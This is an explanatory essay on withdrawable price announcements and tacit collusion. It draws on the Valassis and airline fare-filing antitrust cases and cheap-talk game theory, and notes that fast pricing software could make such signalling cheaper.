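# Proposals That Can Be Withdrawn: How They Help Sellers and AI Agents Coordinate, and How to Detect Them

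## What is a reversible proposal, and what problem does it solve?

A reversible proposal is a public offer or announcement that its maker can withdraw or change before it has cost much. The usual example is a seller that announces a higher price, watches whether its rivals raise theirs, and goes back to the old price if they do not. Economists and competition authorities study the practice because it can bring rivals to a common high price without any private conversation. Pricing software could in principle do this much faster.

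In June 2001 Valassis Communications told its clients that it would raise its minimum price for a full page by five percent, from $6.00 to $6.30 per thousand booklets. Valassis was one of two American publishers of the coupon booklets that come folded into newspapers. It expected the other, News America Marketing, which had about half the business, to raise its price too. News America did not, and it took customers from Valassis. Valassis largely kept to the new price for eight months, then decided it could wait no longer for a favourable signal and reversed the increase in February 2002. This account comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) complaint in *In the Matter of Valassis Communications, Inc* (2006).

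Valassis withdrew the price but did not win back the customers it had lost. In 2004 it was still trying to regain a 50 percent share, and competition with News America had pushed prices below $5. The FTC's charge concerned a conference call with stock analysts that July, in which Valassis's chief executive offered to stop competing for News America's customers and warned that the price war would resume if News America kept pursuing Valassis's. Valassis settled. According to the FTC's summary, the consent order bars the company from making or inviting collusive agreements with other publishers.

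An airline can run the 2001 experiment in days. On a Monday night in August 2012, Delta added $4 to $10 per round trip to many of its more expensive tickets for departures within the week. Competitors declined to match the increase, and within days Delta was withdrawing it, according to Skift's *Delta rolls back upper class fare increase after competitors refuse to match* (2012). A J.P. Morgan analyst counted eight attempts by airlines to raise fares that year, of which four had succeeded.

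The two cases differ mainly in exposure time, which is how long a proposer can lose sales to rivals before it withdraws or they follow. Valassis was exposed for eight months and Delta for a few days. In the early 1990s, U.S. airlines cut exposure time to nearly zero by filing fares that would go on sale only at a future date.

A proposal with no exposure is what game theorists call cheap talk. *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) defines this as communication that is costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. Such talk can still change payoffs indirectly, when listeners act on what they hear (Farrell and Rabin, 1996, *Cheap Talk*). Valassis's price rise cost it more than talk would have, because the company quoted real clients $6.30 and lost some of them. Reversible proposals therefore range from pure talk to a costly trial, depending largely on exposure time.

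### Two sellers at $10

An illustration with invented numbers shows why a seller would bother. Two sellers, A and B, each pay $6 for every unit they sell. If both charge $10, each sells 100 units a day. If both charge $12, each sells 90. If only one charges $12, it sells 40 while its rival at $10 sells 150. Their daily earnings are then:

| | B charges $10 | B charges $12 |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges $10** | A earns $400, B earns $400 | A earns $600, B earns $240 |
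| **A charges $12** | A earns $240, B earns $600 | A earns $540, B earns $540 |

Both sellers would rather charge $12 than $10 if the other did the same, because each would earn $140 more a day. But neither wants to raise its price first, because a seller alone at $12 earns $160 less a day. For a single day, $10 is the better choice whatever the other seller charges. It earns $400 instead of $240 if the rival is at $10, and $600 instead of $540 if the rival is at $12. That makes $10 the competitive price, the one that results when each seller does the best for itself in a single round.

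Collusion is conduct that keeps rivals' prices above that level. If A and B settle at $12, their customers pay $360 a day more for the 180 units they still buy, and 20 units go unsold. Harrington, in *Collusion in Plain Sight* (2022), describes collusion as an outcome above the competitive one, combined with a scheme of rewards and punishments that gives each firm a reason to maintain it.

Collusion is explicit if the rivals agree on it in words and tacit if they do not, but some cases are hard to classify. In *Tacit Collusion in Oligopoly*, Green, Marshall and Marx (2013) suggest that if firms communicate at the outset and never again, economists would call the result explicit collusion, while lawyers would probably call it a tacit agreement. A public price rise that rivals silently match is even harder to classify, because the rise is both an ordinary business act and a message. The usual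 detection tools also fit this case poorly. Duso, Harrington and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, every statistical screen for cartels proposed so far assumes that the firms have a hidden agreement.

### Reaching an understanding and keeping to it

Rivals who want to raise their prices from $10 to $12 have two problems. They must reach a common understanding that $12 is the price, and then keep to it. Green and colleagues call these initiating and implementing a collusive arrangement.

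Economic theory explains a good deal about how sellers keep prices high once they are there. Suppose A and B both charge $12 and can see each other's price at the end of the day. A can cut its price to $10 and earn an extra $60 today. If B responds by returning to $10 permanently, A then earns $140 less on every later day, so a seller that expects to be in business next week keeps its price at $12. Folk theorems generalise this result. If sellers are patient enough, or rounds of competition are close enough together, the threat of a return to low prices can sustain even the price a monopolist would choose.

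That argument doesn't explain how the two sellers get to $12 in the first place. "Charge $10 every day" is just as stable as "charge $12 until somebody cuts", and if two sellers start with the first pattern, neither has a reason to leave it alone. Green and colleagues write that folk theorems "have nothing to say" about how collusion starts. Farrell (2023), in *The Oligopoly Problem, Trigger Strategies, and "Coordinated Effects"*, traces the gap to the method. Game theorists look for patterns of play that nobody wants to depart from, given what everyone expects of everyone else, so they assume these shared expectations rather than derive them. The details of the expectations can matter a great deal. In Farrell's example, one firm will start a price war if it sees any price below $100, and the other if it sees any price below $101. The first firm charges $100, the second reads this as cheating,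 and the war begins after a single round.

The difficulty of the first problem depends on the market. It is easiest for two petrol stations that sell an identical product, can see each other's signs, and can change their prices instantly. Green and colleagues accept that such a pair might reach the monopoly price without communicating, since there is one obvious price to aim for and a rival can respond to any cut immediately, but they think such cases are rare. When products differ, sellers no longer share a single best price, and each will favour a different split of the gains. Even petrol stations seem to need help coordinating. Canadian investigators found retailers telephoning one another to agree on pump prices and on when to raise them.

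Fear of going first adds to the difficulty. Green and colleagues model it with two stations that each choose a high or a low price at the start. If both choose high, they share the monopoly profit from then on. After any other start, both end up at the low price and earn nothing further. A station that starts high alone sells nothing and loses its fixed costs, while its rival gains the same amount. They conclude that a seller who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either price will choose the low one. With their payoffs, this is true only if the long-run value of colluding is less than twice the first-round loss, a condition they do not state. Patient sellers with a lot to gain would take the risk at even odds. So fear deters sellers when the first-round loss is large compared with the value of colluding, and a seller can reduce that loss by limiting how long it is exposed.

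A reversible proposal directly addresses the first problem. When A announces $12, it names a price and settles who leads, so B no longer has to guess either. Because A can go back to $10, it loses only a limited amount if it is wrong about B. Harrington states that for this to pay, the leader must expect rivals to respond before it has spent too long at a price disadvantage.

The option to withdraw also helps a little with the second problem, because it gives B a reason to follow. If B expected A to stay at $12 regardless, it would keep its own price at $10 and earn $600 a day. If B expects A to give up soon, it can follow and earn $540 a day that may last, or stay at $10 and earn $600 a day that will soon fall back to $400. Harrington accordingly treats the retraction of a price rise as the punishment in a simple collusive scheme. Valassis therefore seems to have made a mistake by holding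 its price for eight months, since News America was earning the equivalent of B's $600 throughout that time.

Reversible proposals suit simple understandings, such as "everyone goes up five percent", because a price rise conveys only one number or a few. In the 1950s, American makers of electrical generators rigged their bids by using the phase of the moon to decide whose turn it was to win. Green and colleagues note that nobody could have hit on that scheme without prior communication, and no sequence of announced and withdrawn prices would plausibly have conveyed it either.

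### The same device without a victim

Reversible proposals can help people coordinate on things other than prices. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined two people who must meet in Manhattan but cannot communicate. He suggested that two tourists would both go to the Empire State Building, and two New Yorkers to Grand Central Station. A tourist and a New Yorker would presumably miss each other. If one of them could post "Grand Central at noon, unless you object", they would know where to meet. The message takes little effort to send and commits neither person, so its author can still change it. The other person has good reason to go along because both want to meet.

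Choosing a technical standard is similar but involves some conflict. Two firms may both gain from using the same plug, but each would prefer its own. In one of the payoff tables Farrell uses for such games, the players get 2 and 1 if they match on the first option, 1 and 2 if they match on the second, and nothing if they fail to match. In his 1987 article on cheap talk, which also covers this case, Farrell finds that talk helps the parties coordinate some of the time, but cannot achieve full coordination if there is even a small conflict between them.

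The $12 price differs from the meeting place in two ways. First, B's immediate interest is to stay at $10, so the proposal isn't enough without some expectation about later days to support it. Second, the customers pay for the agreement but have no part in making it. The harm comes from what A proposes and to whom, and proposing and withdrawing look much the same in every case.

Much the same pattern also appears when no seller is proposing anything to a rival. Sellers announce price changes because customers want to know about them, and they drop planned increases for ordinary reasons. *Carriers Abandon Rate Increases* (International Association of Movers, 2026) reports that in January 2026 container-shipping lines put off rate increases planned for February because demand between Asia and northern Europe was weak. Increases that last are just as hard to interpret. American airlines pushed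 through six industry-wide fare increases in the weeks after 1 March 2026, and Boynton (2026), in *Daily Memo*, quotes the chief operating officer of Southwest Airlines: "Those all stuck, which means all carriers participated." Fuel was expensive and volatile at the time, so each airline had its own reason to charge more, and the increases fit a shared rise in costs about as well as they fit coordination.

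### Why software might use it more

A manager who raises a price has to wait for sales figures, news of competitors and perhaps a meeting before deciding whether to reverse the increase. A software agent can post an offer, read the rival's response and withdraw the offer within seconds. If the sellers in the illustration make their sales evenly through the day, a minute alone at $12 costs A about eleven cents. Because that loss is so small, A can be wrong often and needs little confidence in B before each attempt. It can try again an hour later, or try $11 instead. Fast withdrawal also leaves B very little to gain by holding back, since B earns at the rate of $600 a day only for the short time before A withdraws.

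A gets this saving only if B is also quick. If B's software checks prices once a day, B will probably never see an offer that lasts a minute, so A must leave it up long enough to lose real sales. Two fast agents that watch each other continuously are in much the same position as the two petrol stations, where the posted price can itself serve as the proposal and neither side needs to make a separate announcement.

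## How did airlines negotiate fares through announcements they could withdraw?

On 21 December 1992, the U.S. Department of Justice sued eight large airlines and the company that distributed their fares. The department alleged that the airlines had used the company's database to propose fare increases to one another, bargain over them and reach agreement, often before anyone could buy a ticket at the new price. The airlines denied breaking the law. All of them settled before trial, so no court tested the government's account, which is the main basis for this section.

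The department gave that version in two papers explaining the settlements to the court: the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1992) and *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al* (1994), which appeared in the Federal Register. The second is better evidence because it quotes some of the airlines' internal notes.

### The fare database

The eight airlines were Alaska, American, Continental, Delta, Northwest, Trans World, United and USAir. They were among the owners of the Airline Tariff Publishing Company (ATP), which collected the fares of virtually every domestic airline and sent them to the computer reservation systems that travel agents used. The industry needed a service like this because each airline served thousands of city pairs, such as Dallas–Chicago, offered many fares on each, and changed them all the time.

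Filing fares in advance also had an innocent origin. Until the late 1970s the Civil Aeronautics Board regulated air fares and required airlines to post changes early so it could approve them. Anne Bingaman, who headed the department's antitrust division when the case ended, described this history to reporters, according to an Associated Press story in the Roanoke Times (1994). The airlines kept filing fares in advance after the board stopped regulating them.

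Every fare in the database had a code for the type of ticket, a dollar amount, a set of rules (such as how early the passenger had to book) and a list of permitted routes. An airline could also attach up to two footnotes, and the alleged negotiations took place largely in these. A footnote could contain a first ticket date, when the airline planned to start selling a future fare, or a last ticket date, when it planned to stop selling a fare already on sale. Neither date was binding, so the airline could move it, or delete a future fare before selling any tickets at that price.

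Each footnote had a short label, such as "A" or "32", called a footnote designator. An airline could put the same designator on fares in many markets to show its rivals that it regarded those fares as one package.

Each airline sent its changes to ATP at least once every weekday. ATP processed them and sent everyone's changes to the airlines and the reservation systems. Many changes didn't change the ticket price and only added, moved or removed a date, or replaced one designator with another. An airline that filed a proposal on Monday could have its rivals' answers within a day or two. If the first ticket date was two weeks away, the airlines had time for about ten rounds of filing.

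### How a fare increase went through

The table below follows the sequence the government alleged, with invented fares and dates. Airlines A, B and C all sell a ticket for $200, and A wants the price to be $220.

| Day | What the airlines file | What travellers pay |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, week 1 | A files a $220 fare with a first ticket date of Monday, week 3, and puts a last ticket date on its $200 fare | $200 |
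| Tuesday, week 1 | B files the same $220 fare with the same dates | $200 |
| Wednesday, week 1 | C files a $210 fare with the same dates | $200 |
| Friday, week 2 | All three postpone their dates by a week | $200 |
| Tuesday, week 3 | C replaces its $210 fare with a $220 fare | $200 |
| Monday, week 4 | The $220 fares go on sale and the $200 fares disappear | $220 |

Travellers keep paying $200 for three weeks while the airlines settle on the new price. Then all three fares rise on the same day.

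The alleged negotiations were more complicated than the example in the table, where C's counterproposal concerns only the amount. Airlines also responded by adding city pairs or ticket types to the package, or by leaving some out, and one set of proposals could cover thousands of markets. They often exchanged filings for several weeks and repeatedly postponed, or "rolled", the first ticket date to gain time. A Continental employee explained that the new fares "can be delayed again and again until we have the full cooperation" of the other carriers. This is some of the most direct evidence in the case because an airline might postpone an increase for many reasons of its own, but the employee gave the rivals' consent as the reason.

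Airlines pressured any rival that held out. If it wanted a smaller increase, or none, the others filed lower fares on routes that mattered to it and offered to withdraw them once it agreed. If it wanted to raise fewer fares, the others refused to raise any until it accepted the whole package.

The U.S. Department of Justice wrote that airlines could reach a consensus in this way "at virtually no cost", because no airline had to sell at the higher fare while waiting for its rivals to respond. If seller A in the earlier illustration could file its $12 price with a first ticket date two weeks ahead, it would keep selling at $10 until then and lose nothing, and B would gain nothing by stalling.

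Some risk remained, since a rival could withdraw its matching fare just before the increase took effect. But the other airline would see this in the next set of filings and could then return to its old fare, so it would be alone at the higher fare for about a day.

### Trading one discount for another

Airlines had more to disagree about than the two sellers at $10. Their costs on a given route differed, and one airline's nonstop flight often competed with another's connecting service. Each airline particularly wanted high fares on routes to and from its own hubs, the airports where it gathered connecting passengers, because its market shares and profits were largest there. On a rival's hub routes, it might prefer to charge less. The footnotes let airlines trade fare increases. Airline A could accept increases it did not want in two markets if airline B did the same in two others.

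The government alleged that airlines used similar trades to get rid of discounts. Suppose airline A starts selling a cheap fare on a route that is important to airline B. B responds with a cheap fare on one of A's more profitable routes, with a last ticket date only a few days away. To make sure A sees the connection, B copies the amount and code of A's discount and uses a designator that appears on none of its other fares with that date. B may also match A's discount on the original route, with the same date and designator. A can now see that B is offering to remove its discount if A removes the first one. A accepts by putting a short last ticket date on its own discount. Both fares expire, and higher prices return on both routes.

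The department's real example has the same structure. In April 1989 American offered discounts on a few flights a day between its hubs in Dallas and Chicago. Delta, which had weak demand on that route, offered the discounts on all its flights. American matched Delta on all of its own flights, but with a last ticket date a few days away. It also filed the discount for only two flights, with a future first ticket date, to show what it preferred. And it filed discounts between Dallas and Atlanta, two of Delta's hubs, with the same amounts, designator and last ticket date as on the Dallas–Chicago route.

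A Delta pricing employee called American's Dallas–Atlanta fares an "obvious retaliation". Delta withdrew its Dallas–Chicago discounts and filed new ones for only two flights. American then removed its Dallas–Atlanta fares before their last ticket date. A round trip between Dallas and Chicago now cost many travellers up to $138 more.

The department argued that American's early withdrawal showed the last ticket date was a message to Delta, not to customers. That argument is persuasive about American, but the evidence about Delta is weaker. The employee's note proves only that Delta understood why American had cut its fares, and a company can understand a threat and give in to it without agreeing to anything. "Virtually no cost" also describes this episode less well than it describes a future fare. Travellers could buy the Dallas–Atlanta discounts while they lasted, so American presumably gave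 up some revenue to send its message.

Designators also helped airlines interpret a rival's fare cuts. Without one, an airline cannot easily tell whether the rival is cheating on an understanding or punishing another airline for cheating. If it mistakes a punishment for cheating, it may cut its own fares and start a price war, much like the firms in Farrell's example that expected $100 and $101. A shared designator identified the cut as a punishment and linked it to the fare that had provoked it. A plain price rise can convey only a number or two, but the airlines' filings could include conditions, reasons and links between markets, and the alleged bargains were correspondingly complex.

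### Why travel agents could not follow the exchange

Airlines and travel agents used the same database but saw very different things. The airlines ran, or paid others to run, programs that sorted each day's changes by date, designator and market. Bingaman told reporters that proposals sharing a tag would appear together "on a computer printout on every airline executive's desk".

Travel agents used reservation systems that displayed one market at a time, usually for a particular flight on a particular day, and left out the designators. An agent who looked up Dallas–Atlanta in April 1989 could have found American's cheap fare but would have seen nothing connecting it with Chicago. Agents also had little reason to look for such patterns, since their job was to sell tickets at current prices. The U.S. Department of Justice called the exchange "essentially private", even though anyone could look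 up a filed fare.

### The two legal claims

The U.S. Department of Justice sued after a three-year investigation, according to its announcement, *Justice Department Files Price Fixing Suit Against Eight Airlines* (1992). The department made two claims under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute.

The first was that the eight airlines had made a series of agreements to fix prices, from April 1988 or earlier until at least May 1990. The government said it had identified more than fifty of these agreements, covering hundreds of city pairs. Some were busy business routes such as New York–Chicago, and others were small ones such as Klamath Falls, Oregon, to Tampa, Florida. Price fixing of this kind is illegal whatever its effects.

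The second claim, also against ATP, covered the period from April 1988 to the day of the suit. The department alleged that the airlines had agreed to operate the database in a way that made coordination unnecessarily easy. On this claim, a court would have had to weigh the system's harms against its benefits, but the government would not have needed to prove any particular deal over fares. The government argued that the footnotes had also helped airlines coordinate without reaching a deal.

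Bingaman did not think the distinction between filings and speech mattered much. In the Los Angeles Times' *Six Airlines Settle Suit Over Fares*, she compared the airlines' exchanges to the conversations that conspirators traditionally hold "over the telephone or in hotel rooms". The department still brought a civil case rather than a criminal one, mainly because it wanted a court order to stop the practice. It also thought the history of compulsory advance filing would make criminal intent hard to prove beyond a reasonable doubt. United and USAir settled the day the suit was filed, and the other six airlines and ATP settled in March 1994, on terms that included a ban on first ticket dates.

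### What it cost travellers

Press reports in March 1994 gave two totals for the harm, $1.9 billion and half a billion dollars. Bingaman said that some of the fare increases were $8, and that an extra $8 on tickets sold from 1988 to 1992 would have cost consumers $1.9 billion. This implies about 240 million tickets and assumes that every one was overpriced by $8, including those sold in the more than two years after May 1990, the latest date the government gave for the price-fixing agreements. The $1.9 billion figure illustrates how a small increase adds up, but it is not an estimate of what travellers lost.

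The half-billion figure is harder to trace. The Deseret News attributed it to the antitrust division on 17 March 1994 without explaining how it was calculated. The same story also gave the $1.9 billion figure. The half-billion figure may come from confusion with a private lawsuit that passengers filed in 1990 over the same conduct. The airlines settled that suit for $458 million, and a judge in Atlanta approved the settlement in March 1993, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Approves Coupons for Air Travelers* (1993).

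That sum doesn't measure harm either. It covered discount coupons, court costs and lawyers' fees, according to the Deseret News' *Air coupons mailed in price fixing case* (1994), and IBM, the largest claimant, was to receive about $3.3 million in certificates. A settlement depends on what each side expects from a trial, and a coupon costs an airline less than its face value if the seat would otherwise have been empty. Ten states later obtained another $40 million in discounts on state and local government travel, according to NAAG, the association of state attorneys general.

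The department's own estimates of the excess cost varied. A later speech put it at up to $2 billion. The press release on the settlement put it at over $1 billion, according to a summary in MLex's *US DOJ reaches antitrust settlement with United, American, Alaska airlines* (1994). The title of that release, listed among the U.S. Department of Justice's *1994 Press Releases*, mentions "hundreds of millions of dollars", but this refers to what consumers might save in future.

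Only one published figure comes from an economist comparing what travellers paid with what they would have paid otherwise. Jonathan Baker, the government's expert, examined one agreement in 29 of the 400 markets it affected and estimated that it cost consumers at least $11 million there. At the same average cost per market, the agreement would have cost about $150 million across all 400, though the 29 may well have been the busiest. Fifty agreements at $11 million each would come to $550 million, but the department presumably picked a strong example. A total in the hundreds of millions therefore seems plausible, but the government's filings don't establish it.

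### The airlines' defence

American's general counsel, Anne McNamara, said that the practices "benefited the traveling public and were consistent with the law", and that American had settled because "litigation is expensive". Its outside lawyer had made the same points in a letter to the department in January 1994. American held out longer than United and USAir partly because it could not tell which similar practices the settlement would forbid, and it signed after the department clarified this. The airlines also said they settled the passengers' suit to avoid a long and expensive trial.

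A company would have had reason to say this whether or not it had fixed prices. Antitrust plaintiffs in the United States can recover three times their losses, so even an airline that expected to win might have preferred to settle. The settlements are therefore weak evidence of whether the airlines had fixed prices.

The claim that travellers benefited is easier to check. Advance notice of a fare could in principle help people decide when to buy. Michael London, a traveller who also owned shares in one of the airlines, made this argument in the only public comment on the 1994 settlement. His travel agent used to scan the system for reduced fares that would start later, and London planned trips around them. The department replied that such fares changed frequently during the airlines' negotiations and often never went on sale. It published the correspondence in June under the same case name,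 *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al* (1994).

The department had already reported that ticket dates were wrong 54 percent of the time. In 28 percent of cases a fare stayed on sale for fifteen days or more after its last ticket date, and in 13 percent the airline withdrew it early. Early withdrawals did more harm, because travellers who trusted the date had to pay more, while those who hurried to buy a fare that then continued lost little. So the dates may have been of some use to people like London who watched them closely. But none of the airlines had a consistent policy on how many days' notice to give, which is hard to explain if the dates were meant for customers.

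## When can a message that binds nobody change what rivals do?

An airline that filed a future fare could delete it before selling any tickets at that price. Its rivals knew this and responded anyway. The theory of cheap talk explains when people should act on a message that its sender is free to ignore, which depends mostly on what the sender would gain by being believed. Economists have developed the theory since the early 1980s, and later that decade Farrell applied it to messages about what the sender plans to do.

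### When both sides want the same outcome

Baliga and Morris (2002), in *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk*, use a simple example. Two firms that do business together each decide whether to invest in new software. Investing costs 90. It earns 100 if the other firm invests too, and nothing otherwise. Each cell shows firm 1's profit, then firm 2's:

| | Firm 2 invests | Firm 2 does not invest |
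|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 invests** | 10, 10 | −90, 0 |
| **Firm 1 does not invest** | 0, −90 | 0, 0 |

This game has two stable outcomes. If both firms invest, neither wants to back out, and if neither invests, neither wants to invest alone. Investing is risky because a firm that invests alone loses 90. Without communication, a firm should invest only if it is more than 90 percent sure that the other will.

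Now suppose firm 1 can say "I will invest" before the two firms choose. If firm 2 believes this, it does best by investing, and firm 1 then does best by keeping its word. Farrell and Rabin call such a message self-committing, because the speaker wants to carry it out once the listener believes it. Farrell argued that this is enough to make the message credible, in which case both firms invest and earn 10.

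Firm 2 could also ignore everything firm 1 says. Firm 1 would then have no reason to choose its words carefully, which would justify ignoring them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every cheap-talk game has one. Farrell and Rabin consider it absurd when the players share a language and have no reason to lie. They argue that people start from the usual meaning of a message and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

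### Aumann's objection

Aumann (1990), in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing*, thought that listeners should apply a stricter test and be persuaded by a message only if its sender would not want it believed when it is false. Farrell and Rabin call a message that passes this test self-signalling.

Suppose we change the software game slightly, so that each firm gains an extra 1 whenever the other invests, whether or not it invests itself. Firm 1 now wants firm 2 to invest even if firm 1 plans to stay out. It would say "I will invest" whatever it planned to do, so firm 2 learns nothing from the message. In the original game, firm 1 earned nothing if it stayed out, whatever firm 2 did, so it had no reason to lie.

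Baliga and Morris make the objection precise by letting only firm 1 know its cost, which is 90 with probability four-fifths and 110 with probability one-fifth. At a cost of 110, firm 1 never invests. Without talk, firm 2 doesn't invest either, because a four-fifths chance of earning 10 doesn't make up for a one-fifth chance of losing 90. If each firm loses 1 when the other invests, firm 1 reports its cost truthfully, and both invest when it is low. But if each firm gains 1 when the other invests, firm 1 claims to have a low cost even when its cost is high, so firm 2 ignores the message. Neither firm then invests in any equilibrium, even though both would earn slightly more from investing together than in the first case.

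Farrell had already discussed the criticism in 1988. According to *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000), he found it compelling if the sender decides what to do before speaking, but thought matters "rather unclear" if the sender decides afterwards. Charness tested both orders with students, who coordinated far better when the sender wrote the message before choosing an action. A seller that announces next month's price usually still has time to decide what to charge, which is the order in which talk worked better.

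In *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, Ellingsen and Östling suggest another reason why a self-serving message might work. In one of their games, a player can take 10 for certain or gamble on getting 11 or nothing. The gamble yields 11 if the other player acts sensibly, but the first player must be about 91 percent sure of that for the gamble to be worthwhile. A message from the other player can provide that assurance. On this view, people listen partly because they doubt that everyone understands the game, a doubt that the standard theory rules out.

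None of this helps much when two sellers meet only once. In the earlier illustration, if B raises its price to $12, A earns $600 instead of $400 when A charges $10, and $540 instead of $240 when A charges $12. A therefore wants B to charge $12 whatever A plans to do, so A's message "I will raise my price" is not self-signalling. It is not self-committing either, because A earns most at $10 even if B believes the message and raises its own price. B would also do better at $10, even if it trusted A.

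### What repetition changes

Sellers who meet every day can back up a price of $12 by threatening to return to $10 for good if either undercuts it. Whether the threat works depends on the discount factor δ, the value today of a dollar earned tomorrow. Interest hardly matters over a single day, so δ mostly reflects how likely the two sellers are to still be competing tomorrow.

A can compare its choices as daily averages, with today given a weight of 1 − δ and all later days together a weight of δ. If it stays at $12 it earns $540 every day. If it cuts to $10 it earns $600 today and $400 on every later day. Staying is at least as good if

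540 ≥ 600(1 − δ) + 400δ.

The right-hand side equals 600 − 200δ, so the condition is δ ≥ 0.3. The threat to go back to $10 is believable because $10 is each seller's best price when it expects the other to charge $10.

A threshold of 0.3 is very low for sellers who check prices daily. The condition is harder to meet when a price cut goes unnoticed. If B takes *n* days to discover it, A earns $600 a day until then, and the condition becomes δⁿ ≥ 0.3. With δ at 0.99, secret undercutting pays only if A can hide it for at least 120 days.

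Many patterns are stable besides $12 every day and $10 every day. The sellers could charge $12 every second day and $10 in between, backed by the same threat, if δ is at least about 0.55. They could start any of these patterns on any date. Although talk was useless when the sellers set prices only once, they need some way to choose among these patterns when the game repeats.

The table below shows that choice with δ at 0.9. "Try $12" means charging $12 until the other seller charges less, then $10 for good. The figures are average daily earnings in dollars, A's first:

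| | B tries $12 | B stays at $10 |
|---|---|---|
| **A tries $12** | 540, 540 | 384, 420 |
| **A stays at $10** | 420, 384 | 400, 400 |

This has the same structure as the software game after the change that made lying attractive. A proposal to try $12 is now self-committing, because each seller wants to try $12 if the other does. But it still isn't self-signalling, because if A secretly plans to stay at $10, it averages $420 if B believes the proposal and $400 if B doesn't. Farrell and Rabin reach the same conclusion about two firms that might agree to restrict output. But they warn against treating such invitations as harmless, and cite laboratory evidence that talk about prices helps firms collude.

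A doubtful message might be enough, partly because a patient B doesn't need much confidence that A will follow through. By trying $12, B risks $16 a day on average to gain $120, so it should try if it thinks the chance that A will do the same is above 16/136, or about 12 percent. At a δ of 0.5, B would need to be 67 percent sure, so impatient sellers have much more use for proof of sincerity. A patient B mainly needs a reason to think that A has this particular price in mind, starting today. An announcement provides one, even if B suspects that A may be bluffing.

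Farrell and Rabin also note an exception to Aumann's objection. An invitation to collude becomes self-signalling if cheating leads to something sufficiently worse than never having colluded. In the illustration, a false proposal brings A an extra $200 on the first day. With δ at 0.9, a price war that left A earning $377 a day afterwards, instead of $400, would outweigh that gain. A would then propose collusion only if it intended to collude. But B would probably lose money in the price war too, and would need its own reason to continue it.

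B can't tell from any of this whether A is patient, because a patient A and an impatient A would both claim to be patient, much as both types of firm 1 claimed to have low costs. A would give better evidence by raising its price to $12 first, and losing sales while it waited, than by only saying it is patient.

### Disagreement over which price to choose

So far the sellers have considered only one high price. If their costs differ, A might want $12 and B $11. Each would prefer its own price but would rather accept the other's than stay at $10. Farrell studied talk in situations like this. The payoffs mentioned earlier, 2 for matching on one's own favourite and 1 for matching on the other player's, show how much talk can achieve.

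If two players cannot talk and have no convention, each picks their own favourite two-thirds of the time in the equilibrium that treats both alike. They match in four cases out of nine and earn 0.67 each on average.

In Farrell's model, both players announce an option at the same time. If the announcements agree, they act on them, and otherwise they play as if nobody had spoken. With these payoffs, each player announces its own favourite four-fifths of the time, because it wants its favourite but also wants to avoid deadlock. They now match 62 percent of the time and earn 0.93 each. A second round of announcements raises their earnings to 0.996 each. Further rounds never raise them above 1, which either player could have earned by letting the other choose. If the players always matched and took equal turns getting their favourite, they would average 1.5 each.

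The players do much better if only one of them speaks. That player names its favourite and the other accepts, because a payoff of 1 is better than nothing. Industries in which the same firm always moves first may avoid much haggling this way, although the leader gets the better deal. The airlines could instead trade a concession on one route for a concession on another. Farrell's players cannot do this because they have only one thing to settle.

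Economists disagree about how much talk alone can achieve. In Jamison's model, players reach an efficient outcome if they have unlimited time to exchange messages and choose them optimally. Farrell and Rabin deny that this holds in general, because disputes over which outcome to choose can use up much of the gain. In *Let's talk it over*, Crawford (2017) questions whether the resulting "agreements" involve a full meeting of minds. If Crawford is right, two sellers could agree on a price yet understand their agreement quite differently.

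### Reports that help rivals catch a secret price cut

Talk can also help sellers keep to an understanding they already have. In the illustration, B would notice a price cut at once, because its sales would fall from 90 units to 40. But in many industries sellers negotiate prices privately, and their sales vary so much that a seller can't tell from one bad month whether a rival has cut its price.

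Awaya and Krishna (2016), in *On Communication and Collusion*, model firms that never see each other's prices or sales but send each other sales reports that nobody can check. The firms keep prices high while their reports roughly agree and start a price war when they don't. This deters undercutting because the firms' sales rise and fall together when they charge the same price, and much less so when one of them undercuts. A firm that undercuts can therefore no longer predict what its rival will report, so it can't reliably send a false report that agrees.

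An example with invented numbers shows how much this can help. Suppose half of all months are slow for B, and a secret price cut by A would raise that to 55 percent. If B started a price war after every slow month, A's cheating would raise the risk of war only from 50 to 55 percent, and honest sellers would be at war half the time. Now suppose that when both charge $12, A and B have the same kind of month, slow or not, 95 percent of the time, but that once A cuts its price, its sales tell it nothing about B's. Honest reports would disagree 5 percent of the time. After cheating, A's best strategy would be to report a slow month every time, and its reports would still disagree with B's 45 percent of the time.

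Awaya and Krishna prove that, under certain conditions, firms that exchange reports can come close to the profits of a perfect cartel, while firms that don't exchange them cannot. Sales must be noisy enough to hide a price cut but closely correlated when prices are equal.

Real cartels exchanged sales figures, but they could often check them eventually. Spector (2020), in *Cheap talk, monitoring and collusion*, describes monthly reports among makers of lysine, citric acid and zinc phosphate, and weekly reports among vitamin makers. In several cases, reliable figures followed about a year later. In Spector's model, early reports let firms correct an accidental shift in market share quickly, without a price war, by moving sales back to the firm that lost them. Firms report honestly because the later figures would expose any lie. For some values of the model's parameters, firms can keep prices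 near the monopoly level in every period only if they exchange early reports.

More information does not always help a cartel. *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) explains why some cartels prefer to keep their members' data private. A firm that knows exactly what its rivals are doing can also see when undercutting them would be most profitable.

Sales reports matter less in a market like the airlines', where every firm could see every filed fare. They also cover only past sales, so firms cannot use them to propose a new price. A footnote designator came closer to both reporting and proposing, because an airline could use it to show a rival which fare cut was a punishment and what would end it.

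### Announcements that change how buyers bargain

Some cartels fixed list prices or fuel surcharges but left each member free to offer discounts. Almost nobody pays such list prices, and the members could still compete away the increase in private negotiations. Harrington and Ye (2019), in *Collusion through Coordination of Announcements*, argue that the practice can still work because a high list price makes buyers bargain less hard.

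In their model, each of two sellers knows whether its own costs are low or high and announces a list price, which buyers treat as a clue to those costs. Some buyers then negotiate with one seller and others with both. A low list price attracts buyers who approach only one seller, but it also encourages them to demand a better deal. A low-cost seller can accept harder bargaining in return for more customers more easily than a high-cost seller can, so in a competitive market list prices can accurately indicate costs. If every buyer negotiated with both sellers, a low list price would attract no extra business and every seller would claim to have high costs.

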